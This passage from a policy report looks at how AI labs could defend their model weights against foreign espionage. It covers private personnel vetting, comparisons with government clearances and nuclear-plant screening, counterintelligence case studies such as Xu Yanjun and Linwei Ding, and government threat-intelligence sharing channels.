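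Monitoring staff after they join is easier, since employers can watch most of what happens on their own systems. But the draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues lists monitoring in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois, as an open question. California matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there.

### SenL, the private substitute

The SL5 Task Force designed its Sensitivity Levels, or SenL, around these limits. Each job at a lab gets one of five levels, based on its access to protected models and the systems that guard them. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate jobs and SenL-5 covers the custodians of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues outline the scheme in the standard and leave the detailed definitions to a companion document.

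| Level | Checks and monitoring | What the employee must accept |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Baseline checks, periodic criminal checks and account audits; fresh screening every 18 months | Standard non-disclosure agreement and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Deeper vetting than SenL-1, with similar monitoring | The same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Deeper vetting and closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
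| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and with references | Giving notice of travel; two-person approval for critical operations |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews, intensive monitoring of sensitive systems and fresh screening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the job |

Employees at every level fill in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's. The lab checks it against sources that a private company may lawfully use. Only people at SenL-5 may go unescorted into the rooms that house the SL5 network, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers, needs a SenL-5 escort who logs what they do.

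A lab's own vetting is better than a clearance in one respect, because the lab sees the answers and can act on them, for instance by moving an employee with serious debts to less sensitive work. A company whose staff hold government clearances can't use their SF-86 answers this way, because its security officer may check them only for completeness.

SenL's main weakness is that a lab has no independent government record to check people's disclosures against. Someone who leaves a foreign bank account off the form may never be caught, and a false answer to an employer doesn't carry the same criminal penalty as one to the federal government. Thiergart and colleagues describe private vetting as "inherently limited" and use two-person approval for important operations partly to make up for it.

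Two-person rules can work well if malicious insiders are few and don't know each other. If one custodian in 500 works for a foreign service, the chance that both people in a random pair do is about one in 250,000. But an OC5 attacker wouldn't recruit at random. It would look for two people who work the same shift, or recruit one and use that person to deceive the other. The rule still makes the attacker do more work, which gives the lab more chances to notice.

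The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a revised text of the standard, is more explicit about the government's role. It says that vetting for the highest levels is still being researched, and offers labs two ways to meet the requirement. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides who passes. The task force says this gives the strongest assurance, but the government has to agree and may need new legal powers. The other is SenL, which labs can use without the government, though the task force thinks it would benefit greatly from government information.

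That last point suggests a middle option, in which the government keeps its files secret and tells a lab only whether it has a serious concern about a particular person. It would have to be careful, since a foreign service might infer from a refusal that its agent had been discovered. Officials might also stay silent about a suspect so they could keep watching him, which would leave the lab worse informed than it thought.

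### The nuclear precedent

The United States already vets the staff of some private companies without giving them clearances. Section 149 of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1986, requires the operators of nuclear power plants to fingerprint people who will have unescorted access to a plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission passes the prints to the FBI, which checks them against its criminal records. The results go back to the operator, which pays for the check and decides whether to let the person in. The commission's rules also require operators to check work history, credit and references, assess applicants psychologically, and watch for worrying behaviour after granting access.

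This is close to what a lab would need. The workers don't have to handle government secrets, and the operator doesn't have to find a sponsor, because the law covers every licensed plant. A similar statute for frontier labs could cover everyone with access to the weights, including the 360 people in the earlier example who can't get clearances.

But the FBI check would contribute less than the comparison suggests. It searches criminal records, which is useful against a violent or dishonest employee. A foreign service placing an agent at a lab will choose somebody without a criminal record. A version of the law designed for labs would also have to require a check of counterintelligence files and specify what the government may tell the employer.

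US nuclear law also has a more demanding model. The Code of Federal Regulations sets out how the Energy Department decides who may have access to classified matter or to special nuclear material, which means plutonium and certain kinds of uranium, so the government vets people to protect a dangerous material as well as secrets. Congress could in principle require similar vetting for access to the weights of the most capable models. But nuclear material is easier to define, and a lab might produce new sets of weights every week, so a law would have to specify which ones it covered.

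### Whether clearances catch spies

The case for government vetting would be weaker if clearances didn't work, and some of the most damaging spies in American history held them.

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, started selling secrets to Moscow in 1985 and passed two CIA polygraphs before his arrest in 1994. He had paid $540,000 in cash for a house while on a government salary. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, first spied for Moscow in 1979, and the FBI never gave him a polygraph before arresting him in 2001. Ana Montes had already agreed to help Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She passed a polygraph in 1994 and worked at the agency until her arrest in 2001.

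Of the three, vetting at hiring could have caught only Montes. Ames and Hanssen started spying after the government had cleared them, so catching them depended on later monitoring. Continuous vetting might pick up evidence like Ames's house today, though somebody would still have to follow up the alert. ClearanceJobs reported that companies want to know how long alerts take to resolve and that some people with unresolved alerts are still working in trusted jobs.

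These cases don't show how often clearances succeed, because nobody can count the people who didn't apply for fear of an investigation, and agencies seldom publicise the agents they turn away. The government can't say much about the quality of investigations either. GAO put the clearance process on its list of high-risk programmes in 2018, partly because there were no measures of that quality. Any specific figure for how much clearances would cut a lab's insider risk is therefore a guess.

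There is still good reason to think government records would help. In a hypothetical lab, 1,000 people have sensitive access and two of them work for a foreign service. If the lab's own screening flags half of the agents and 3% of the loyal staff, it will flag about 31 people, one of them an agent, and miss the other agent. The lab couldn't fairly dismiss all 31, and it would have no good way to tell which one was the agent. The same problem arises whenever spies are rare and the test is imperfect. An intelligence agency that knew something about even a few foreign recruiters might be able to pick out the agent.

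Collecting so much personal information creates the risk that it will be stolen. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most federal background investigations, disclosed that hackers had stolen the records of 21.5 million people. American officials linked the theft to China. The hackers took about 5.6 million sets of fingerprints, along with SF-86 forms, which list applicants' debts, foreign relatives and past drug use. Such information would be very useful to anyone trying to recruit or blackmail American officials.

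The theft may have exposed some of the labs' own staff, because labs have been hiring from US intelligence agencies and anyone who applied for a clearance before 2015 may be in the stolen files. A foreign service could therefore know the most about a lab's most carefully vetted employees. A lab that gathers a Private SF-86 from every employee would also be creating a smaller version of the same target. If labs are at or just below SL3, they can't count on keeping these forms from a state. They could reduce the danger by deleting the forms after vetting or keeping them offline.

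### What vetting means for foreign-born researchers

American labs employ many foreign-born researchers, and only those who are US citizens can get clearances. A green card is not enough, even after years in the country. Naturalised citizens are eligible, although family abroad may count against them.

The exception to the citizenship rule is a limited access authorisation, for rare cases in which a non-citizen has unusual skills that a government contract urgently needs and no suitable citizen is readily available. A senior official has to approve it, and it doesn't cover Top Secret information, intelligence information or the government's communications-security material. If a lab adopted the SL5 Task Force's first option, and the government applied its existing citizenship rules, the lab would have to move many of its researchers away from the weights. Some would probably leave for rival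 labs, perhaps in another country.

The three spies described above were all American citizens, but they are weak evidence that citizenship is a poor guide to loyalty, because the agencies they worked for hired only citizens. They do show that a foreign intelligence service can spy on an organization that employs no foreign nationals. If a lab adopted a citizens-only rule, a state could still approach the remaining staff.

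The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control US exports of military technology, provide another way of screening people. Section 126.18 covers foreign companies that receive such technology under a US licence and want to share it with employees of other nationalities. One way to qualify is to screen those employees for "substantive contacts" with countries under US arms embargoes, such as China. These contacts include regular travel to the country, a home, salary or business relationship there, and continued contact with its agents. Nationality alone doesn't disqualify anyone, but an employee with substantive contacts is presumed to be a risk.

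This section doesn't govern how American labs hire, but they could borrow its approach by asking everyone who handles the weights, including US-born citizens, the same questions about travel, money and contacts. That would be easier to defend under discrimination law than a rule based on citizenship, and it is closer to how foreign intelligence services find recruits. SenL already requires staff at SenL-3 and above to report foreign contacts.

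Contact-based screening would still burden honest people most. A researcher from China who phones her parents every week and visits them each summer has the ties that the rule treats as a warning. Those ties are also a real vulnerability, since the Chinese government can threaten her family whether or not she is loyal to it. The lab would have to decide case by case, and might keep her on work that gives her no access to the model weights while she has close family within that government's reach.

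It would also depend heavily on what people choose to report. A researcher with nothing to hide will report the weekly phone call, but an agent will leave out the meeting with his handler. A lab can ask to see passports and notice some undeclared trips from its own records, but it can't check the answers against border records or an intelligence agency's list of known recruiters. Thiergart and colleagues list the right screening standard for non-US citizens and overseas offices as an open question.

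## Government counterintelligence

When vetting fails to keep a spy out, the next defence is counterintelligence, which means finding, investigating and disrupting foreign spies and the people they recruit. A lab can do some of this internally, but only a government can lawfully pursue an investigation back to the foreign intelligence service.

### Powers that a company lacks

A corporate insider-threat team watches the company's own systems and buildings. It can read work email, log who opens which file and suspend an employee who behaves oddly. It loses sight of him when he goes home and picks up his own phone. A counterintelligence service has several ways to keep looking:

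- It can get a court order for secret surveillance. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the government applies to a special court that sits in secret. For a person living in the United States, the judge must find probable cause to believe that he is an agent of a foreign power.
- It can recruit informants inside the foreign service, who may know the names of its agents. It can also turn a recruited employee into a double agent, who keeps talking to his handler on the government's instructions.
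- It can compare cases. A lab that receives a suspicious invitation sees one email address, while the FBI may recognise the address from an investigation at another company.
- It can arrest a spy. If he is a diplomat with immunity, the State Department can order him out without giving a reason. In 2020 the United States closed China's consulate in Houston, which American officials described as a base for spying and theft of research.

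The FBI leads counterintelligence inside the United States, and the CIA leads it abroad. Executive Order 12333 of 1981 sets out that division, and the National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA any police powers or internal-security role. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center coordinates the agencies' work. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency handles threats to defence contractors, and companies with a facility clearance must report suspicious foreign contacts to the government. A lab without a clearance has no such duty, but it can call the FBI.

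A company that copied the FBI's methods would quickly break the law. The federal Wiretap Act makes secretly intercepting other people's conversations a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Employers can monitor work accounts because staff consent to it as a condition of the job, but that consent doesn't cover their homes or personal phones. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before it is recorded. Breaking into a suspected spy's email account would violate the Stored Communications Act and probably the main federal anti-hacking law. Paying a foreign official for a list of that country's agents would break the country's laws and perhaps the US ban on bribing foreign officials.

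A firm can hire private investigators, including retired FBI agents, but they lose their legal powers when they retire.

### How the FBI caught Xu Yanjun

Xu Yanjun was a deputy division director in the Ministry of State Security (MSS), which runs China's foreign intelligence operations. He wanted the design of a jet-engine fan made by GE Aviation, an American manufacturer. The Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* outlines the operation that caught him. *United States v. Xu* (Davis, 2024), the opinion that decided his appeal, adds detail, as does *How the Cincinnati FBI cracked the Chinese spy case at GE Aviation* by WCPO, a local television station that obtained a sealed FBI affidavit.

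1. In March 2017 a man who claimed to represent a university in Nanjing contacted a GE engineer on LinkedIn and invited him to give a talk. The engineer accepted without telling GE. Before leaving, he copied five proprietary, export-controlled GE documents to his own laptop. His colleagues thought he was going to a family wedding.
2. In China he met Xu, who used a false name, and accepted $3,500. When the projector wouldn't work, he let a university employee plug a USB drive into the laptop that held the five documents.
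3. The FBI learned of the trip. Neither the bureau nor GE has explained how. On 1 November agents carried out a search warrant on the engineer's home, phone and car and interviewed him. He agreed to cooperate and later signed a deal that protected him from prosecution.
4. Judges approved warrants for online accounts that Xu and the supposed university official used. Messages in Xu's iCloud account described his operations and the technologies he wanted.
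5. The FBI kept the conversation with Xu going. The Justice Department says agents posed as the engineer, while Davis writes that the engineer contacted Xu at the FBI's direction. In January 2018 Xu asked for design information, and the FBI arranged for him to receive a two-page GE document with a label warning that it was proprietary. GE's experts approved everything that went to Xu.
6. The engineer told Xu that he couldn't visit China that spring because GE was sending him to Europe. Xu agreed to meet him in Belgium. American prosecutors gave the Belgian authorities the evidence they required, and Belgian police arrested Xu in Brussels on 1 April 2018.

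Belgium extradited him that October. A jury in Cincinnati convicted him in November 2021, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years. He had served less than seven years when President Biden granted him clemency in November 2024, and he went home in a prisoner exchange with China.

GE supplied expert advice and a harmless document, and it kept quiet. The Department of Justice's 2018 announcement, *Chinese Intelligence Officer Charged with Economic Espionage Involving Theft of Trade Secrets*, credits GE's cooperation and internal controls with protecting the company's information. This gives the controls too much credit, since the engineer had carried five restricted documents to China and let a stranger connect a drive to his computer. GE described the damage as "minimal".

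If GE had discovered the trip by itself, it could have dismissed the engineer and reviewed his downloads. Xu would have lost one contact and moved on to the next. GE couldn't have opened Xu's iCloud account, so it wouldn't have known that he ran other agents. One of them was Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago. Xu gave him the names of at least nine people to try to recruit. Ji then joined the US Army through a programme for foreigners with useful skills, and planned to become a citizen and get a Top Secret clearance. Xu had also told an agent at a French engine maker's site in China to plant malware on a visiting employee's laptop.

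A lab couldn't count on getting the same result. Xu was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States, and the plan worked only because he agreed to travel. The FBI can't arrest an officer who stays in China, and the US attorney in charge told WCPO that the best chance of an arrest was in one of 11 European countries with an FBI office and workable extradition. The FBI also had time, because stealing an engine design takes many documents and conversations. A lab's weights could be stolen in one transfer, and an arrest ten months later wouldn't recover them.

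### Espionage cases at AI companies

The best-documented theft from an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he stole thousands of pages about Google's AI technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he moved more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account over roughly a year from May 2022. The files covered the chips, data centres and software that Google uses to train large models. A few months after the transfers began, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company. While he was in China, an intern scanned his badge at the office to make it look as if he was at work.

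According to the indictment, Google noticed nothing until December 2023, about a year and a half after the first upload, when it detected further uploads and then reviewed its records. Its logs already contained the evidence, so better monitoring, which any lab can buy, might have stopped him much sooner.

The government had more trouble proving economic espionage. In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He found too little evidence that Ding had the Chinese government in mind while copying the files. Ding applied to a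 Chinese government-backed talent programme, but only later in 2023. Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding was sentenced to a year less a day and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing his conviction, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network.

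An unskilled thief took a year's worth of files from a company with one of the strongest security teams in the industry. A trained agent backed by an intelligence service would presumably do better.

In the most recent case, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room in San Francisco on 30 September, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Someone had plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier. Security footage showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, near the room on several dates, though he had no authority to attend meetings there. OpenAI told the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October.

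OpenAI did much of this alone. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, quotes the company as saying it used its own AI models to understand the device and identify who had planted it. OpenAI said it had no sign that the employee had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting, says prosecutors then found more than 160 hours of recordings on the engineer's personal laptop, including a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. It also says he had been in touch with Saudi officials, including the communications minister, and had repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI work tool, about the company's dealings with Saudi Arabia. According to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings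 allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, he uploaded some of the recordings to Dropbox. OpenAI could search its own systems for the Codex questions, but it had no right to search his laptop.

These are allegations, and Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer and say the government has shown no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence. Accounts of the recorder also differ. OpenAI called it sophisticated, while the Romanian report describes it as rudimentary. Prosecutors have charged him under the law against secret recording, the same kind of law that would stop OpenAI from bugging his home. In late November Chhabria, who is also handling this case, questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody without evidence for a more serious charge.

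A foreign state can also get someone hired at a company without sending him to the country. North Korea has thousands of IT workers who use stolen identities to get remote jobs at Western companies, mainly to earn money for the regime. An accomplice in the United States receives the company laptop and keeps it on at home, so the worker seems to be logging in from America. In July 2025 a court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who ran a "laptop farm" of this kind, to eight and a half years in prison. Her scheme placed workers at more than 300 American companies.

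Some of these workers also steal data. In June 2025 prosecutors said that one scheme had given an overseas worker access to export-controlled files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. KnowBe4, a security training company, admitted in 2024 that it had hired a North Korean for its internal AI team. He had passed four video interviews and a background check using the stolen identity of a real American with a clean record. KnowBe4's security staff caught him when his new laptop began loading malicious software, and they cut off the laptop within about half an hour.

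A lab can defend itself against laptop farms quite cheaply by making every new employee collect their laptop in person. Finding the network is harder, because each employer sees only one worker who seems to live at an ordinary address. Only an investigator who can get a warrant to search the house can discover that it holds laptops from different companies. In June 2025, the FBI and its partners searched 29 suspected laptop farms in 16 states.

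### How far a lab can get alone

Labs already try to prepare staff for approaches by spies. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes an OpenAI training scenario in which a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

Training helps because a foreign service may have to approach many people to recruit one. If it approaches 20 employees and 19 turn it down, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of reporting the approach, the lab has about an 86% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁹) of hearing about at least one. Loyal employees can therefore expose a recruiter even if few of them speak up. But they have to recognize an approach before they can report it, and an approach can look like a normal invitation to lecture at a university.

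The GE engineer hid his invitation and Ding hid his Chinese companies, so a rule requiring staff to report foreign contacts would probably have caught neither. But it would have given their employers a simple reason to dismiss them once they were discovered.

Monitoring and two-person rules don't depend on employees being honest. Limiting how much data can leave a lab's network and requiring a second person to approve each transfer would have made Ding's method much harder. These controls do less to protect research methods, because someone can hide a microphone in a meeting room without approval. Regular searches for hidden devices help against that. A camera covering the OpenAI conference room, which had none when someone planted the recorder, would also have helped.

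When these measures work, the lab learns that one employee is stealing. It usually can't tell whether he is working for a government, a competitor or himself, and the answer changes what it should do next. Dismissing him stops a thief who works for himself, but a foreign service will try to replace him and may already have another agent in the building. Randy Watt, whose consultancy sells security assessments, told Mint that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He offered no evidence for the number, but a lab has no good way to disprove it. Investigators did learn of Xu's other targets from his account.

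### Where the government falls short

The FBI has many companies to protect. In January 2022 Christopher Wray, then its director, said that it had more than 2,000 open investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information and technology, and that it was opening a new counterintelligence case on China about every 12 hours. That is more than 700 new cases a year. Kash Patel, the current director, said when announcing Alfozan's arrest that protecting American AI was among the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. The FBI doesn't publish how many agents work on it.

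The FBI's priorities can also shift quickly. In autumn 2025 Senator Mark Warner released figures showing that nearly a quarter of FBI agents were working on immigration enforcement. The effect on counterintelligence is unclear, because some of those agents may have come from duties unrelated to spying. A lab that relied on the FBI would have no say in how it assigned its agents, though the lab could decide what its own security team worked on.

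Government counterintelligence also often catches spies late. Xu had been targeting aviation companies since at least 2013, and his agent Ji had served in the US Army, before investigators caught either of them. In the Google and OpenAI cases, the company noticed the problem before the FBI got involved. The public record therefore contains little evidence that the government spots spies in AI labs before the labs do, though it might not show cases the FBI stopped quietly.

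The government can also suspect the wrong people. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage that soon reached universities. MIT Technology Review compiled its own database of the cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and only about a quarter had been convicted. Many cases had no clear link to spying, and in several, prosecutors accused scientists of hiding Chinese affiliations on grant forms.

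Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was one of them. FBI agents watched him for nearly two years and found no espionage. Prosecutors instead charged him with fraud over his disclosures to NASA, and a judge acquitted him in 2021. The government charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who then led its national security division, said he had found no bias in the decisions he reviewed, but that grouping the cases under one name had fed a harmful perception of bias.

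Davis notes that Xu generally targeted people with connections to China, and ignoring that pattern would make agents less effective. But spies are rare, so ancestry or a family visit is very weak evidence against any particular person. Agents who treat it as strong evidence will spend months on people like Hu while a recruited employee with no Chinese ties goes unexamined. The OpenAI case, for instance, involves Saudi Arabia.

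Wrongful suspicion also deprives the labs of information. Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities after the initiative began, and 72% said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers. China supplies much of the world's best AI talent, and a Chinese-born engineer who has followed Hu's case may hesitate to tell his employer about an odd invitation from Nanjing, since the report could lead to an investigation of him. If fear cut the chance of reporting in the earlier example from one in ten to one in fifty, the chance that the lab hears of at least one approach would fall from 86% to about 32%. In the GE case, by contrast, the FBI gave an engineer who had broken the rules a reason to cooperate, and he helped the bureau catch his recruiter.

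## Classified threat intelligence

Classified threat intelligence is secret government knowledge of attackers' plans, tools and targets. By spying on a foreign intelligence service, a lab's own government may learn of a plan to break into the lab's computers before it happens. Much of this intelligence comes from intercepting communications and breaking into foreign computers, which is called signals intelligence. In the United States, the NSA does most of this work.

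### What an agency can know that a security company cannot

Security companies learn about hackers mostly from the hackers' victims. Firms such as Microsoft and Google see activity on a very large number of devices, and when they find an attacker's program on one device, they can look for it on the rest. This works well against an attacker who hits many targets, but it gives little warning of an attack that has not started.

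A signals intelligence agency can watch attackers from inside their own networks. In 2018 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had broken into the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian state hacking group, in 2014. The Dutch could watch the group at work, and a hacked security camera showed them who came and went. When Cozy Bear attacked the US State Department in November 2014, the Dutch passed on what they saw, which helped American defenders respond to each move.

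An agency with this kind of access can read the orders a hacking team receives, so it may know which lab the team has chosen and when its superiors expect results. It can also copy tools and learn about software flaws that the team hasn't used yet, which a security company can't study until someone uses them.

A lab can't legally copy the Dutch method, because breaking into a foreign hacker's computer is a crime in the United States even if the hacker attacked first. It could buy undisclosed software flaws from the brokers who sell them to governments and protect itself against those, but its attacker would probably have different ones. A 2017 RAND study of more than 200 undisclosed flaws estimated that outsiders discover and publish only about 6% of a set of such flaws in a year.

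Agencies also see only part of what attackers do. According to de Volkskrant, the Dutch access lasted between one and two and a half years. The US government blames Cozy Bear for the SolarWinds attack of 2020, and by then the Dutch had lost that access.

### How a warning travels

Suppose the NSA intercepts a foreign officer's order to his team to get into a lab's network by March, through a flaw in the software staff use to log in from home. The NSA would probably classify its report Top Secret, because anyone who read the exact words would know which of the officer's channels the agency was listening to.

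Before the lab can use the information, NSA officials have to approve a version that hides the source. Analysts often write a summary with a lower classification below a marked line, called a tearline, so that other officials can pass it on. The warning loses detail each time the agency shares it more widely.

| Version | Who may read it | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret report | Cleared officials whose work requires it | The officer's name, the order, the deadline, the flaw and the channel the NSA intercepted |
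| Secret summary | Lab staff with a clearance, including a temporary one | Which foreign service is interested in the lab, and roughly how it plans to get in |
| Unclassified notice | The lab's whole security team | Three internet addresses to block, and advice to replace the remote-access software |

Officials weigh the value of warning the lab against the risk to the source. If the lab removes the software the day after the officer gives his order, he may guess that someone is reading his messages. He would then change channels, and the NSA would lose its view of his other operations. De Volkskrant reported that Dutch officials were angry when Americans told the press that a Western ally had helped.

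The government can show the Secret version to people who don't normally hold clearances. An FBI official told Reuters in 2013 that the bureau had given bank security officers one-day clearances during a wave of attacks on bank websites. They watched a classified video briefing at more than 40 FBI field offices. This is quick, but attendees can't tell the engineers who run the firewall what they learned, so an executive might order a product removed without being able to explain why.

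An unclassified notice is less informative but easier to use. The security team replaces the software, blocks the three addresses and searches its old records for connections to them. The search may be the most valuable step because it can reveal that the attacker is already inside the network.

Warnings can arrive too late to block an attack. If the attackers use each server for 20 days, and the NSA identifies one on the tenth day and takes two weeks to approve a notice, the lab will block an address that they have already abandoned. The lab's old network records would still show whether they had used it. A lab that keeps those records for years will therefore learn more from late warnings, and any lab can pay for the storage.

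The government may also keep a flaw secret so that it can use it for spying. American officials decide case by case whether to tell the product's maker, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The makers had already fixed some of the others, and the agency kept the rest secret. A lab has no way of knowing whether its equipment contains one of those secret flaws.

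### The channels and who may use them

The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, founded in 2020, is probably the most useful existing channel for a lab. NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* lists free services for the defence industrial base, the companies that supply the American military. They include a filter that blocks connections to malicious sites and a private line through which NSA analysts share non-public intelligence, some of which comes from the agency's own interception. More than 1,000 industry partners had signed up by May 2024 (NSA, 2024).

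A company qualifies if it has an active contract with the Department of War (the Pentagon) or access to the department's non-public information. Signing up can take less than 30 minutes and is far easier than getting a facility clearance. The leading labs have been able to qualify. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

But the NSA designed the service to protect military information, and a company that loses its military work may also lose access to it. The agency has no duty to look for threats to a lab's weights.

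The NSA also has an AI centre, which it founded in 2023 as the AI Security Center and now calls the Super Intelligence Security Center. According to NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, it looks for weaknesses in AI systems, publishes advice and works with industry. Its mission is to help the government's most sensitive systems and the defence industry adopt AI securely. It may help a lab that supplies those customers, but its main purpose isn't to protect the lab from theft.

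The Pentagon runs a separate sharing programme for its suppliers. Executive Gov reports that any organisation in the military supply chain, including small research organisations, can join if it handles sensitive unclassified information. Company contacts need an approved digital certificate and must sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to DC3, the Pentagon's cyber crime centre.

Companies without military work depend mainly on CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency. Its Automated Indicator Sharing programme sends out unclassified, machine-readable warnings, such as the addresses of malicious servers. According to SANS, a security training institute, any company can receive the public feed after signing the terms of use. CISA (2025) also published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about security incidents involving AI.

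In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for an information-sharing centre, the AI-ISAC, to spread intelligence about threats to AI security, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Similar centres already serve banks, hospitals and water utilities. In February 2026 a senior CISA official said talks about the AI centre were continuing and he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

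A different body, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, opened first. President Trump ordered its creation in June in *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), and the White House announced its launch in July (White House, 2026). It collects reports of software flaws, many of them found by AI, checks them and helps software makers distribute fixes. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists AI developers among Gold Eagle's intended partners. Companies can apply to take part, and Anthropic was expected to join, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

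Gold Eagle's published job is to fix software flaws. That could help a lab fix them before a state used them, but it is different from warning the lab that a foreign intelligence service has targeted it. The same executive order has the NSA develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and share its assessments with developers "as appropriate". A lab could learn from those assessments how attractive its model would be to a thief, but not who is trying to steal it.

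CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has called for better links between AI labs and the intelligence agencies. It accepts that agencies cannot share some intelligence without exposing sources or methods, but notes that they could still pass on what they have learned from running secure facilities. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, could act as a single point of contact. The Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* also calls for stronger information-sharing channels. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre.

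### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits and privacy claims when they share technical details of an attack in the approved way. The law also protects companies that monitor their own networks for attacks, which might otherwise break wiretapping rules, as CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* explains. It also requires the government to have procedures for sharing classified warnings with people at companies who have security clearances.

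Congress has let the law lapse twice. It first expired on 30 September 2025, during that autumn's government shutdown, and Congress then revived it until 30 January 2026, according to FDD (2026), a Washington research institute. It lapsed again early in 2026 before Congress extended it to 30 September, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The latest extension runs through 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would renew the law through 2035, but the Senate's version has stalled, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long-term renewal over free-speech concerns.

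A lapse wouldn't stop the NSA from warning a lab, since the law mostly protects information that companies send to the government. It would matter indirectly, because agencies often recognise an attack by comparing reports from several companies, and a lab's lawyers may refuse to send its records without legal protection. Trade associations told House leaders in July that Gold Eagle also depended on the law.

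### Who spotted the attacks first

Three well-known campaigns give some idea of how much warning governments provide.

Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. US officials later said the hackers went on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. A private security firm, FireEye, exposed the operation in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools. Its staff had noticed an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. The government's intrusion-detection system for federal networks, which uses some classified indicators, missed the attack because it was built to catch known threats.

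Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, broke into American power, water, transport and communications networks. Microsoft published its findings in May 2023, on the same day as the NSA, CISA, the FBI and allied agencies, and press reports suggested that both Microsoft and American intelligence had found signs of the group that February. In 2024 the agencies said the hackers had been in some victims' networks for at least five years, so they had probably gone unnoticed for about four. The agencies also judged that the group was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis, which would be hard to infer from the victims' computers alone.

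Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, broke into at least nine American telecoms companies and in some cases reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, wrote in January 2025 that the agency's staff had first seen the group on federal networks. That discovery led investigators to servers the hackers had rented, which helped expose the wider campaign. CISA found the hackers by searching computers it was responsible for, not by intercepting Chinese messages.

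A company was the first to detect the SolarWinds hack, a government agency was the first to detect Salt Typhoon, and companies and government share the credit for Volt Typhoon. In all three cases, the hackers were inside for months or years before anyone raised a public alarm, although the US government had strong reasons to look for them. If American intelligence had a reliable view of its main rivals' plans, it should have caught at least some of these intrusions earlier.

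But the public record favours the companies, because they have a commercial reason to announce their discoveries, while an agency that helps a firm block an attack usually says nothing. The FBI made an exception during a debate over the law that lets the government collect foreigners' messages from American internet companies. It said it had used such messages to find Chinese hackers inside a major American transport hub, and that it could tell the operator which part of its network to check. The bureau was defending its powers at the time, and outsiders can't verify the account.

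### The case that companies already see more

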